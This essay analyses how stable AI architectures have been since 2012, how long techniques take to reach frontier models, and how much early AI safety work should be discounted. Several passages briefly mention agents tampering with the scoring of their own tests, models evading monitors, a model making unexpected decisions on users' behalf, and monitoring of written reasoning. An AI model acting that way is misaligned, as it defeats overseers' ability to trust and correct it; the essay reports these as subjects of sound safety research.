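The parts of AI architectures that have lasted since 2012 were already old by then. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and his colleagues had published in 1989 to read handwritten digits in postal codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. The original took three days to train on a workstation and misread 5.0 per cent of the test images, while Karpathy's copy took 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.1 per cent. The results differ slightly, partly because the original images seem to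 be lost and Karpathy had to shrink digits from a later collection.

He kept the arrangement of layers and the number of weights, then added modern methods one after another:

| Change, added to those above it | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.09% |
| −log p as the error, instead of squared distance from a target | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a modern rule for the size of each step | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to a pixel, and longer training | 2.19% |
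| Dropout, max(0, z) and still longer training | 1.59% |

Together, these changes removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes. On the 1989 workstation they would have lengthened training from three days to almost twelve. The new error measure made the test result slightly worse at first, because the network learned its training images perfectly without getting better at new ones. Most of the gain came from the changes in the last two rows, which make it harder for a network to memorise its examples.

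More data helped without any new methods. When Karpathy trained the original network on 50,000 images, about seven times as many as before, its error fell from 4.09 to 2.74 per cent. The modernised network's error fell from 1.59 to 1.25 per cent, but that is only about eight fewer mistakes on 2,007 test images, so some of the improvement may be luck.

Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that he needed a larger network, and so a bigger computer. He also tried a tiny transformer of about the same size, but it could not match the convolutional network. Other modern inventions, such as residual connections, help mainly in much larger networks. A researcher in 1989 who knew the full design of the transformer would have had little use for it.

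Karpathy guessed that the networks of 2055 would be basically the same as those of 2022, but about ten million times larger. His experiment is only weak evidence for this, because he started from a paper he already knew was an ancestor of modern AI. Someone who picked an AI paper from 1989 at random might well have found a set of hand-written rules. Karpathy also noticed a large change in how people used networks. Instead of training a new one for each task, they were increasingly adapting or prompting a big one that somebody else had trained.

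### Swapping the parts of a transformer

Several teams have tested whether parts of the transformer could easily be improved. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than forty published changes on a model with 223 million weights. Each test used the same text and settings, and kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly equal. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference, although their inventors had reported gains.

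A few of the changes did help. A gated activation, in which one half of a layer controls how much of the other half passes through, reduced the error in predicting text from 1.84 to 1.79. A simpler way of normalising the numbers inside the network worked better and ran faster. Mixture-of-experts layers, which add weights without adding much computation, reduced the error to between 1.76 and 1.79. K3 has a gated activation and uses mixture-of-experts layers nearly throughout, so some of the changes that helped in this test have lasted.

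Narang and colleagues checked whether they had built the other versions badly. They wrote to the inventors of twelve techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was right. They also tried 25 settings for the Universal Transformer, which runs its data through the same layer repeatedly. Only two settings beat their first attempt, and none matched the ordinary transformer. OpenAI's Astra reportedly reuses some of its layers similarly, so the idea may have needed a larger model or a better implementation.

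*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights, and found that the best one changed with the amount of computation. The ordinary transformer was not always ahead, but it improved the most as it grew. Going from about 220 million to 740 million weights cut its error by 8.4 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for the Performer, an early design with linear attention.

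A forecaster who read this in 2022 would have had good reason to bet against linear attention, which about three quarters of K3's layers now use. K3 does not contradict the result, which covered only one design of linear attention. K3 uses a much-improved version and mixes it with full attention.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of this kind, compared 19 later changes on a model with 1.2 billion weights. The team first trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much chance affects its average score on twelve language tests. The standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points. Six of the changes beat the unmodified model by more than twice that amount.

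Some of those six could be flukes. If 19 useless changes each have a 5 per cent chance of looking useful, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will. Only two changes passed a strict correction for this. One replaces softmax with a version that gives weak matches a weight of exactly zero, and it raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.2 per cent. The other rearranges the normalisation, and all three attempts to train a model with it at 3 billion parameters failed.

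The paper's title is a little too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues also trained seven of the more promising changes to completion at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They compared them with only one unmodified run of that size, and if that run was unlucky, it might explain part of the gain. But the strict correction may also have rejected some changes that work.

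Developers of the largest models have adopted several parts that did badly or made little difference in this test:

- **Attention residuals**, which let a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers, lowered the score by 6 to 7 points. K3 uses them. In Moonshot's own experiments, a model with attention residuals matched an ordinary one with 20 per cent less training computation, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.
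- **Hyper-connections**, which give data several parallel paths through the network, lowered the score by 2 points and failed to train at 3 billion weights. Raschka notes that DeepSeek V4 uses a constrained version.
- **Gated attention with normalised queries and keys** made no clear difference. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion weights that has both, partly because they make training more stable.

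Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some changes may help only in much larger models, or with settings they did not try. They also simplified some techniques to fit their shared code. Small experiments therefore gave a good idea of how hard it is to improve on the basic transformer, but they were a poor guide to which changes frontier models would adopt.

### How coarse a description can be and still be useful

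"A large neural network trained by gradient descent" describes every frontier system of the past decade, but a sceptic could reply that any field looks stable if you describe it coarsely enough. "A program that runs on a digital computer" fits K3, AlexNet and Cyc, with its hand-written facts, but nobody could have used that description to prepare for any of them. Narrower terms can have the same problem, as when NVIDIA gives K3's architecture type only as "Transformer", which leaves out the linear attention in most of its layers.

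The sceptic is right that stability alone proves little. A better criterion is that a level of description is useful if people can use it to predict properties that safety work depends on. The description must also rule something out. If D is the description, this means that

P(property | D) should be very different from P(property | not D)

where "not D" covers the other kinds of AI that people might plausibly have built. "Runs on a digital computer" fails because it covers all of them. The following table applies the criterion to four properties, with hand-written rules as the alternative:

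| Property | Hand-written rules | AlexNet | GPT-3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can read its workings directly | Yes | No | No | No |
| It has an explicit place for its goals | Often | No | No | No |
| Training data shapes its behaviour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It reasons in readable text | Often | No | If prompted | Yes |

Unreadable weights are the easiest property to predict. Researchers can find out by experiment what parts of a network do, but they cannot learn this by reading a list of 60 million numbers, let alone 2.8 trillion. The network's size matters, because people could understand the robot with about twenty neurons that Yudkowsky liked. Yudkowsky had already pointed out in 2008 that neural networks were opaque, so this prediction does not depend on hindsight.

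The lack of an explicit place for goals is harder to predict from the description. AlexNet is a poor test because a program that labels photographs hardly has goals. AlphaGo is a counterexample because it combined large trained networks with a search for moves likely to win, and its programmers specified what counted as winning. To predict this property, a forecaster would have had to know that developers would let the network choose actions without adding such a search.

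Moonshot, for example, warns that its K3 model "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are unclear, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. K3 has no setting that lets users reduce its initiative, so Moonshot advises them to write stricter limits into the instructions that the model reads before it starts work. Those instructions state explicitly what people want, but the network's response to them still depends on its training.

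The same warning is evidence that training shapes behaviour, as is the effect of more data on Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network. However, a safety researcher cannot tell from the description "a large neural network trained by gradient descent" what the training data will contain. The Atari agents learned from the screen and the score, and did not need to learn what people value. Language models learned a great deal about this from human writing. Researchers who wanted to use that knowledge needed a more detailed description, such as "a network that first learns to predict human text".

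Even a perfect forecast of the architecture would not have been enough to predict readable reasoning, which came mainly from prompting and reinforcement learning. AlexNet had no readable reasoning, GPT-3 wrote out some steps when people asked it to, and K3 always returns its reasoning as text. All three are large networks trained by gradient descent, and GPT-3 and K3 also count as transformers under most definitions.

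K3 seems to depend on this text. Moonshot says K3's output quality can become very unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass its earlier reasoning back to it. That makes the text worth monitoring, although it doesn't prove that everything important appears there. Developers could still move more of the reasoning inside the network, as Astra's looped layers may already do to a limited extent. The result would still be a large neural network trained by gradient descent, but there would be less written reasoning to monitor.

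## How long techniques take to reach frontier systems

Kimi K3's linear attention and mixture-of-experts layers both go back to ideas published in 1991. If such long delays are normal, an outsider might hope to find the architecture of the 2030s in existing papers. One way to check is to measure each technique's lead time, the number of years between its first appearance and its use in most frontier systems.

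### Three dates for each technique

A technique's history has three important dates: when it was first published, when it first produced a convincing result at large scale, and when it came into use in most frontier systems. People can reasonably disagree about all three.

A technique's date of first publication depends on how much it can change and still count as the same technique. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, a rule for choosing each training step, in 2024, according to the optimizer's PyPI page. But NVIDIA points out that developers have used related methods, such as Shampoo, for at least a decade. Linear attention could date from Schmidhuber's 1991 work or from 2020, when researchers derived it from the transformer and gave it its current name.

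The date of the first convincing result depends on who is judging and which measure they use. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in a transformer with a simpler function, the error in predicting text rose by only 2.4 per cent, but the average score on language tests fell by 16 percentage points. Historians also tend to call a result convincing if people adopted the technique soon afterwards, which is somewhat circular.

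Working out when most frontier systems had adopted a technique requires a list of those systems and a description of each. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven leading open-weight models as of 22 September 2026. Ten use mixture of experts, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token, so this technique has clearly become standard. Five combine linear attention with another kind of attention, which is just short of a majority. The list omits the strongest models, whose developers keep their designs private.

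Developers can also abandon a technique after adopting it. MiniMax built models that mixed linear attention with ordinary attention, went back to ordinary attention alone, and then began combining it with sparse attention.

### The lead times of ten techniques

The dates below are approximate. For the years before 2018, "frontier systems" means the best systems for recognising images or processing language, because no general ones existed.

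| Technique | First publication | First convincing large-scale result | In most frontier systems | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 2012 | 2014 | 28 |
| Convolution | 1989 | 2012 | 2014 | 25 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2014 | 2015 | 18 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2025 | 34 |
| Attention | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2 |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 | 6 |
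| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 3 |
| Linear attention in hybrids | 2020 | 2025 | Not yet | At least 6 |
| Muon | 2024 | 2025 | Unclear | At least 2 |

The median of the eight completed lead times is 12 years, but four are between 2 and 6 years and the other four are between 18 and 34. The median also depends heavily on how individual techniques are dated. If mixture of experts is dated from 2017 instead of 1991, its lead time is 8 years and the median falls to 7.

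Leaving out the two unfinished cases, linear attention and Muon, also affects the median. The median of all ten cases will be about 7 years if both become standard within the next two years, and about 22 years if neither ever does.

The median time from a technique's first convincing result to its general use is one year. Mixture of experts, at eight years, is the one large exception. Nearly all the variation in how long techniques take therefore comes from the time before anyone made them work at scale.

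### Mixture of experts, human feedback and Muon

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the mixture of experts in 1991. Several small networks, the experts, each processed the input, and a gating network decided how much weight to give each one's answer. This divided up the task but saved no computation, because every expert ran every time. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google ran only the few experts with the highest gate values:

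output = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k highest-rated experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for the input x, and gᵢ(x) is the weight given to that output. With 64 experts of equal size and k = 2, a layer has 64 times as many parameters as one expert but needs only about twice the computation.

Mixture of experts did well in the 2021 tests by Narang and colleagues, but its inventors had developed it in the same software that the tests used, which may have given it an advantage. The technique was awkward to use because the gate can send too many tokens to a few experts, and training can become unstable. Meta chose an ordinary transformer for Llama 3 in 2024 to keep training stable. That December, DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and within about a year most of the leading open-weight models had a similar design.

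Learning from human feedback took less time. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a formula but easy to recognise. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, about 900 times in all. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that explained their choices:

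P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If clip A scores two points more than clip B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to earn high scores. OpenAI applied the method to summaries of online posts in 2020 and to general instructions in 2022. In the 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and nearly all the leading chatbots of 2023 used human feedback.

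Muon reached frontier systems faster than the other recent cases. If the usual calculation would change a matrix of weights by 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon makes the two changes about equal, so the network also learns from the weaker signal. Its first successes were small, such as cutting the record time for training a simple image classifier on one graphics processor from 3.3 seconds to 2.6.

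Moonshot soon used Muon to train a language model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens, as *MuonAll* (2025) describes. But *Dion* (April 2025) questioned whether Muon would be practical for much larger models. It estimated that Muon's extra calculations would take about 24 seconds per step for a model like Meta's largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights. Over roughly a million steps, this comes to about nine months.

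Three months later, *Kimi K2* described a model with a trillion weights that Moonshot had trained with a modified Muon, without any sudden jumps in error. K2 is a mixture of experts with much smaller matrices than Llama's, which probably helped. By mid-2026 the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 had also used Muon, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), which cites a finding that Muon needs half as much computation as AdamW, the previous standard. A reader of *Dion* would have had good reasons to doubt Muon before *Kimi K2* appeared.

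### Why recent lead times look shorter

The four techniques in the table from before 2000 each took at least 18 years to reach the frontier, while every later technique that has reached the frontier took 6 years or less. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the way people collect the data.

A technique from 2016 with a lead time of 30 years will not enter the table until 2046. Suppose lead times have always been spread evenly between 0 and 30 years. By 2026, all the successful techniques from 1986 would have arrived, with an average lead time of 15 years, but only a third of those from 2016 would have, with an average of 5. The newer techniques would appear to arrive three times as fast, even though the spread of lead times is the same for both years.

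Looped layers may be one of the techniques that are slow to reach frontier systems. The Universal Transformer had them in 2018, eight years before OpenAI's Astra reportedly used a similar idea. Most other frontier models still don't use them.

You can avoid this bias by starting from a finished model and dating the techniques in it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that developers used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. They range from the transformer to methods for splitting training across many chips. The oldest dates from 2014, and the median date is about June 2022, only two to two and a half years before the models came out. The median for the eight architectural innovations is slightly earlier.

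However, this method favours recent ideas, because the AI literature has grown so fast. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* that the number of AI papers per month was doubling about every 23 months. At that rate, half of all AI papers ever written are less than two years old. If developers drew their ideas from the literature at random, the median age of those ideas would be just under two years, which is not far from what Barnett's dates imply. Developers also tend to credit their own work. Five of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

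An older calculation in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* gave a very different answer. For six famous results between 1994 and 2015, including Deep Blue's chess victory and DeepMind's Atari agents, the main algorithm was on average 18 years old and the main dataset less than three. The essay suggested that good algorithms often lie unused until somebody collects the right data. Six hand-picked successes are weak evidence for this, and people may collect a dataset because they already expect an algorithm to work on it. For the techniques in the table, computing power was at least as important. A lack of it held back backpropagation, convolution and the LSTM, so their long lead times are closer to one observation than to three.

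Some of the acceleration is probably real, though, because researchers now test new ideas at scale much sooner. Barnett estimates that the computation used to develop a typical new technique grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding techniques that needed hardly any. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Those in DeepSeek's 2024 paper on a compressed form of attention used about 3,900 times as many, because the paper introduced the technique in a large, finished model. When a technique is introduced this way, the first publication already contains the first convincing result, so outsiders get no warning from the literature.

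Many innovations still take little computation to invent. Barnett found that about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. A university could therefore have discovered them, although proving that they work in a frontier model would often have taken far more computation.

### What secrecy hides

OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and size in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. Other leading laboratories have also become reluctant to describe their best models. Outsiders therefore often have to date a technique's adoption from open-weight models, which usually come later. Press reports in 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts. If they were right, the technique may have been normal at the frontier a year or more before the table's date of 2025.

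When outsiders date adoption too late, lead times look longer than they are, and people may think they have more time to prepare than they do. Outsiders were more than a year behind OpenAI's staff on reasoning models, for example. Secrecy can also make a lead time look too short, if a laboratory uses an idea for years before anyone publishes it. Ideas that laboratories never reveal don't enter the data at all, and Barnett acknowledges that the catalogue leaves out the innovations of closed laboratories for this reason.

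### The ideas that did not take over

Every technique in the table has succeeded or come close. To know whether a reader could have picked them out in advance, we also need the ideas that once looked just as promising. Three examples had famous authors or won prizes:

- **Neural Turing machines** (2014) gave a network a separate memory that it could read from and write to. Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind showed that one could learn to copy and sort lists. They were hard to train, and no frontier system uses the design.
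- **Capsule networks** (2017) grouped artificial neurons so that each group could represent an object's position and angle as well as its presence. Hinton and two colleagues got excellent results on handwritten digits, but the method was slow and did not do as well on complicated photographs.
- **Neural ordinary differential equations** (2018) replaced a stack of separate layers with a continuous change, dh/dt = f(h, t), which a standard equation solver could follow. The paper won a best-paper award at the conference that had published the transformer a year earlier. The idea has influenced image generators but has not replaced layers in language models.

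The neural Turing machine is an especially useful comparison because it appeared within weeks of Bahdanau's translation system. Both used softmax to weight positions, one in a memory and the other in a sentence. A reader in late 2014 who was excited about this mechanism would have been right, but could easily have made the mistake of expecting the neural Turing machine to be the more influential design. It was arguably the more ambitious of the two, since it was meant to learn simple programs.

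A long lead time gives people more time to study an idea, but it does not help them identify which idea will reach the frontier. Suppose that twenty equally promising ideas were in print in 2016 and that one of them reached the frontier in 2026. The lead time was ten years, but a reader in 2016 had only a 5 per cent chance of picking that idea, and would have had to follow 16 of the twenty to have an 80 per cent chance of including it. The odds would have been the same if the idea had been in print for thirty years.

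A success rate of one in twenty is plausible. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes, and only one both passed their strictest test and trained reliably at the larger size. They chose only changes that had already been tested in a model with at least half a billion weights, so the rate for all published ideas is probably lower, although small tests can miss some changes that work.

### Predicting research statistically

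Several teams have tried to build forecasters that improve on these odds. Krenn and colleagues turned 143,000 AI papers into a network of about 64,000 concepts, linking two concepts whenever they appeared together in a title or abstract. In 2021 they used it for the Science4Cast contest. Entrants received the network as it stood in 2017 and had to predict which unlinked concepts researchers would combine by 2020 (*A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers*, 2022).

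Accuracy was the chance that a program ranks a pair of concepts that researchers later combined above a pair that they did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best programs reached about 0.93 across several versions of the task, and exceeded 0.995 when predicting pairs that would appear together in at least three papers. The most successful programs relied on hand-designed statistics, such as how many neighbours two concepts share.

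Even with these scores, most of the pairs a program flags can be wrong, because researchers combined only about 1 to 3 per cent of the pairs. A score of 0.93 roughly allows a program to catch 85 per cent of future combinations while wrongly flagging 15 per cent of the other pairs. If researchers combine 2 per cent of all pairs, only about one flagged pair in ten will be a real combination.

The contest also measured which topics researchers would study, not which would work, and the two can differ. In the same network, the concept with the most links was "decision tree" in 1994, "logic program" in 2000 and "neural network" in 2005, seven years before AlexNet. Neural networks then lost first place and regained it only in 2015. Someone who followed the most popular topics would have backed logic in 2000 and had little reason to stay with neural networks in the years just before they succeeded.

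In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a language model descriptions of two competing methods from the same paper, without the results, and asked which did better on most of the paper's tests. At least one method in each pair was newer than the model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did hardly better than guessing. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a program to look up earlier papers, it chose correctly for 77 per cent of 1,585 pairs.

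The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs about language processing. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of them, no better than chance, while the model was right on 29. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so this doesn't show how well they would judge an idea after months of study. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the model was right 21 times. This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time.

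Even 77 per cent accuracy would be of limited use for picking one winner from twenty ideas. Suppose a program judges each idea separately and is right 77 per cent of the time about winners and losers alike. It will probably flag the winner, but it will also flag four or five of the nineteen losers. A flagged idea then has about a 15 per cent chance of being the winner, which is three times better than choosing at random but still poor odds for anyone who can back only one idea.

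Later work has made such predictions more practical and has reduced the compute they need. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that specially trained small models can match or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas. Its data came from public leaderboards and covered only language processing.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), an Amazon-led study, used more than 2,600 records of real experiments on training and running AI models. Language models ranked proposed changes by predicted performance. Giving them lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the models chose which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8 per cent larger with these lessons,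 and 11.6 per cent larger with lessons from other settings. Adding lessons could help more than switching to a different language model.

These systems could shorten lead times by helping laboratories choose which published ideas to test at scale. But they predict the results of experiments that take days or weeks, on existing tests. Nobody has shown that they can predict which of today's ideas most frontier systems will use in ten years. Researchers could test this on past ideas by training a model only on text from before 2014 and asking it to choose between attention and the neural Turing machine, though the question would have to exclude any later knowledge.

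## Whether early safety work should now be discounted less

Safety research based on a wrong guess about the design of future AI can still be useful, because part of it may apply to whatever developers build instead. How much to discount early work therefore depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much of the work would still apply if it were wrong.

### A model of the foresight discount

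Let p be the chance that the systems that matter will have the design a researcher assumes, and let s be the share of the work's value that survives if they don't. On average, the work keeps

p + (1 − p)s

of the value it would have if the researcher had known the design. The foresight discount is the remainder, (1 − p)(1 − s). Nobody has measured p or s, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

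| Researcher | Assumed design | p | s | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | An agent with an explicit utility function | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 2016 | A deep network that learns mainly by reinforcement | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 2026 | A large network that learns first from human data, then by reinforcement | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.82 |

The discount falls from 72 per cent in 2008 to 42 per cent in 2016 and 18 per cent in 2026. I gave the 2016 researcher a higher s than the 2008 one because any large trained network is hard to interpret and may exploit a badly chosen reward, whatever else it learns from.

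Projects in the same year can differ almost as much. A study of how one kind of attention layer moves information might have p = 0.3 and s = 0.2 even in 2026, and would keep 0.44 of its value. A study of why agents tamper with the scoring of their own work might have p = 0.8 and s = 0.7, and would keep 0.94. A more detailed assumption is less likely to be right, and work that depends on the details usually loses more value when they change.

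In this model, making work less dependent on a particular design adds more value when p is low. Raising s by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the value kept if p is 0.1 and 0.03 if p is 0.7, so the 2008 researcher had three times as much to gain from this as the 2026 one.

### Christiano's bound

Paul Christiano argued in his 2016 essay on prosaic AGI that not knowing the details of a design costs less than people might expect. He considered an extreme case in which every possible design needs completely different safety work, so that s is zero. Even then, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by at most

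1 / (probability of the likeliest design)

If the likeliest design has a 25 per cent chance, the limit is a factor of four.

A researcher who does not know the design can always bet on the most likely one. A quarter of the time the bet is right and she does the same work as a fully informed researcher, so her expected progress is at least a quarter of the informed researcher's. It is higher if some of her work carries over when the bet is wrong. With an s of 0.3, she makes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.48, of the informed researcher's progress, so knowing the design would only about double hers.

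This is an average. In the extreme case, a researcher who works on only one of four equally likely designs has a 75 per cent chance of producing nothing useful. If she divides her time equally among all four, she is sure to make progress on the right one, but she will take four times as long, which may be too long if the systems arrive soon.

The bound also covers only the value of knowing a system's design, which is less than the value of having the system to experiment on. Christiano accepted that having the AI might make researchers several times more efficient, but he doubted that it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

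The bound can badly mislead someone whose list of designs is incomplete. Suppose a researcher gives four designs a 25 per cent chance each, but there is a 60 per cent chance of a design that nobody has thought of. Each of the four then has a 10 per cent chance, and the bound is a factor of ten rather than four. The formula is still correct, but the researcher has put the wrong number into it. If the true design is certain to be something else and nothing carries over, work on the four is worthless and there is no bound.

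Christiano thought the unknown details most likely to be critical were large-scale decisions about architecture, for which there are fairly few possibilities. His argument is reasonable for architecture, since even the AGI-09 survey of 2009 listed neural networks, but it is less reassuring about training. In 2016 OpenAI's founders were planning for robots and games, DeepMind's researchers were building game worlds, and Christiano expected reinforcement learning. None of their published plans described a network that would acquire most of its knowledge by predicting human text.

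### Why the discount has probably shrunk

Every frontier system since AlexNet has learned by gradient descent, although developers have replaced most of the layers. The rule of thumb used earlier for the transformer gives a rough estimate of how likely gradient descent is to remain in use. Under that rule, a design that has led for *a* years has a probability of *a* / (*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years.

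When Ord wrote about nearsightedness in 2014, deep learning had been the leading learning method for about two years, and the experts he cited put human-level AI 26 years away. The rule gives a 2/28, or 7 per cent, chance of deep learning lasting until then. It has now led for 14 years, and Ord's median for transformative AI is about 12 years away, so the rule gives 14/26, or 54 per cent. The longer record alone would have raised the figure from 7 to 35 per cent, and the shorter wait accounts for the rest of the increase.

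Researchers can also now test their ideas on real models. In 2008 they had nothing resembling an advanced AI to experiment on, which is partly why so much early work concerned an ideal agent. METR can now detect agents tampering with their tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute can measure how often a model evades a monitor. A researcher can also estimate s instead of guessing it, by developing a method on an ordinary transformer and then trying it on a hybrid such as Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. This would show whether the method depends on one kind of layer, though not whether it would work on designs that nobody has built.

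Short timelines strengthen the case further. Christiano guessed in 2016 that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. AI that arrives soon is also more likely to have a familiar design, so present work is best suited to the cases in which it matters most.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 25. By the rule of thumb, the present learning method has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 5 years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting 25, which averages 55 per cent. If work counts ten times as much in the early case, the weighted average is

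(10 × 0.74 + 1 × 0.36) / 11 ≈ 0.70

This is the value of p for the 2026 researcher in the table. The tenfold weight is only Christiano's guess, but any weight above one shifts the answer in the same direction.

### Counting by research instead of years

The estimate of 74 per cent (14/19) assumes that we are seeing gradient descent at a random point in its period of dominance and know nothing else about it. It also assumes that a replacement is as likely to appear in a given year now as it was in 2013. This second assumption is doubtful because far more people work on AI now.

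The alternative is to measure age by research effort. If cumulative effort doubles every two years, close to the rate at which Krenn and colleagues found the number of AI papers growing, researchers will do as much work in the next two years as they have done since 2012. The same rule then gives the present method a 50 per cent chance of surviving those two years, compared with 88 per cent (14/16) when age is measured in calendar years. Over five years, cumulative effort grows almost sixfold and the chance falls to 18 per cent.

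The record since 2016 is a rough test of the two ways of counting. In 2016 gradient descent had led for four years, so counting by calendar time gave it a 4/14, or 29 per cent, chance of lasting until 2026. Counting by effort gave it about 2 per cent. It did last, an outcome about twelve times as likely by the first method as by the second. But choosing gradient descent as the example because it lasted biases the test. The LSTM also looked secure in 2016, but most leading language systems had dropped it by 2019.

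Research effort and calendar time might both be partly right as bases for the discount if new ideas get harder to find, so that each hour of research achieves less than it used to. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by METR that suggests some values in between. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

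If all research on AI design moved at twice its old speed, the next five years would be worth ten:

| How to count the next five years | Chance that gradient descent lasts | Value kept if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 74% | 0.84 |
| 1.3 times the old pace | 68% | 0.81 |
| Twice the old pace | 58% | 0.75 |
| Three times the old pace | 48% | 0.69 |
| Cumulative effort, doubling every two years | 18% | 0.51 |

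METR measured how fast capabilities grew at one company, not how fast designs go out of use. The middle rows also assume a constant pace, while Mowshowitz expects it to rise. Even well-informed people have underestimated the pace. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

I put more weight on the upper rows than on the last one, mainly because gradient descent has already lasted through about seven doublings of research effort. But even in the last row, the work keeps about half its value, because s then matters more than p.

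### Why stability may be a poor guide

One critic of present safety research compared it to work on the horse manure problem in 1890s cities. New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to clear the manure. Cars then replaced the horses, ending that problem but bringing exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which few people could have prepared for.

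The comparison with the move from horses to cars supports a moderate discount better than an extreme one. Runaway horses also injured pedestrians, so collisions were a danger before and after the move, although air bags and traffic lights would have been little use against a horse. Similarly, the problems in the safety agendas of 2016 lasted longer than the proposed remedies.

A change in training can also alter what safety researchers need to know without changing the architecture. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that top scores on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. No new architecture took over that year, though the timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the faster progress. The turn to reasoning models also gave safety researchers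 long written reasoning to monitor.

Applying the same rule of thumb to particular features of training gives much less comfortable figures:

| Feature | Standard since | Chance of five more years | Safety work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2012 | 74% | Methods for finding out what trained weights do |
| Pre-training on text | 2018 | 62% | Using what models have learned about human values from people's writing |
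| Long written reasoning | 2024 | About 30% | Monitors that read the reasoning |

The rule considers only age, so it probably underrates features that developers are trying to keep. For example, OpenAI's researchers say they limited the looping in Astra to preserve readable reasoning. Still, a researcher who builds such a monitor should not use the 74 per cent figure.

Future models might also keep learning after release, as would the agents Sutton's company hopes to build. They might use the same layers and gradient descent as today's models. But much of today's safety testing takes place before release, and developers would learn less from it about how such a model would behave months later.

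### What happens when AI does the research

AI now does a large part of the work that might produce the next design. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure that share. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of the measured work entirely alone.

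Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. The 26 per cent figure is rough because Anthropic's own models did the rating, but generous rating alone can't explain a rise from less than 1 per cent in six months.

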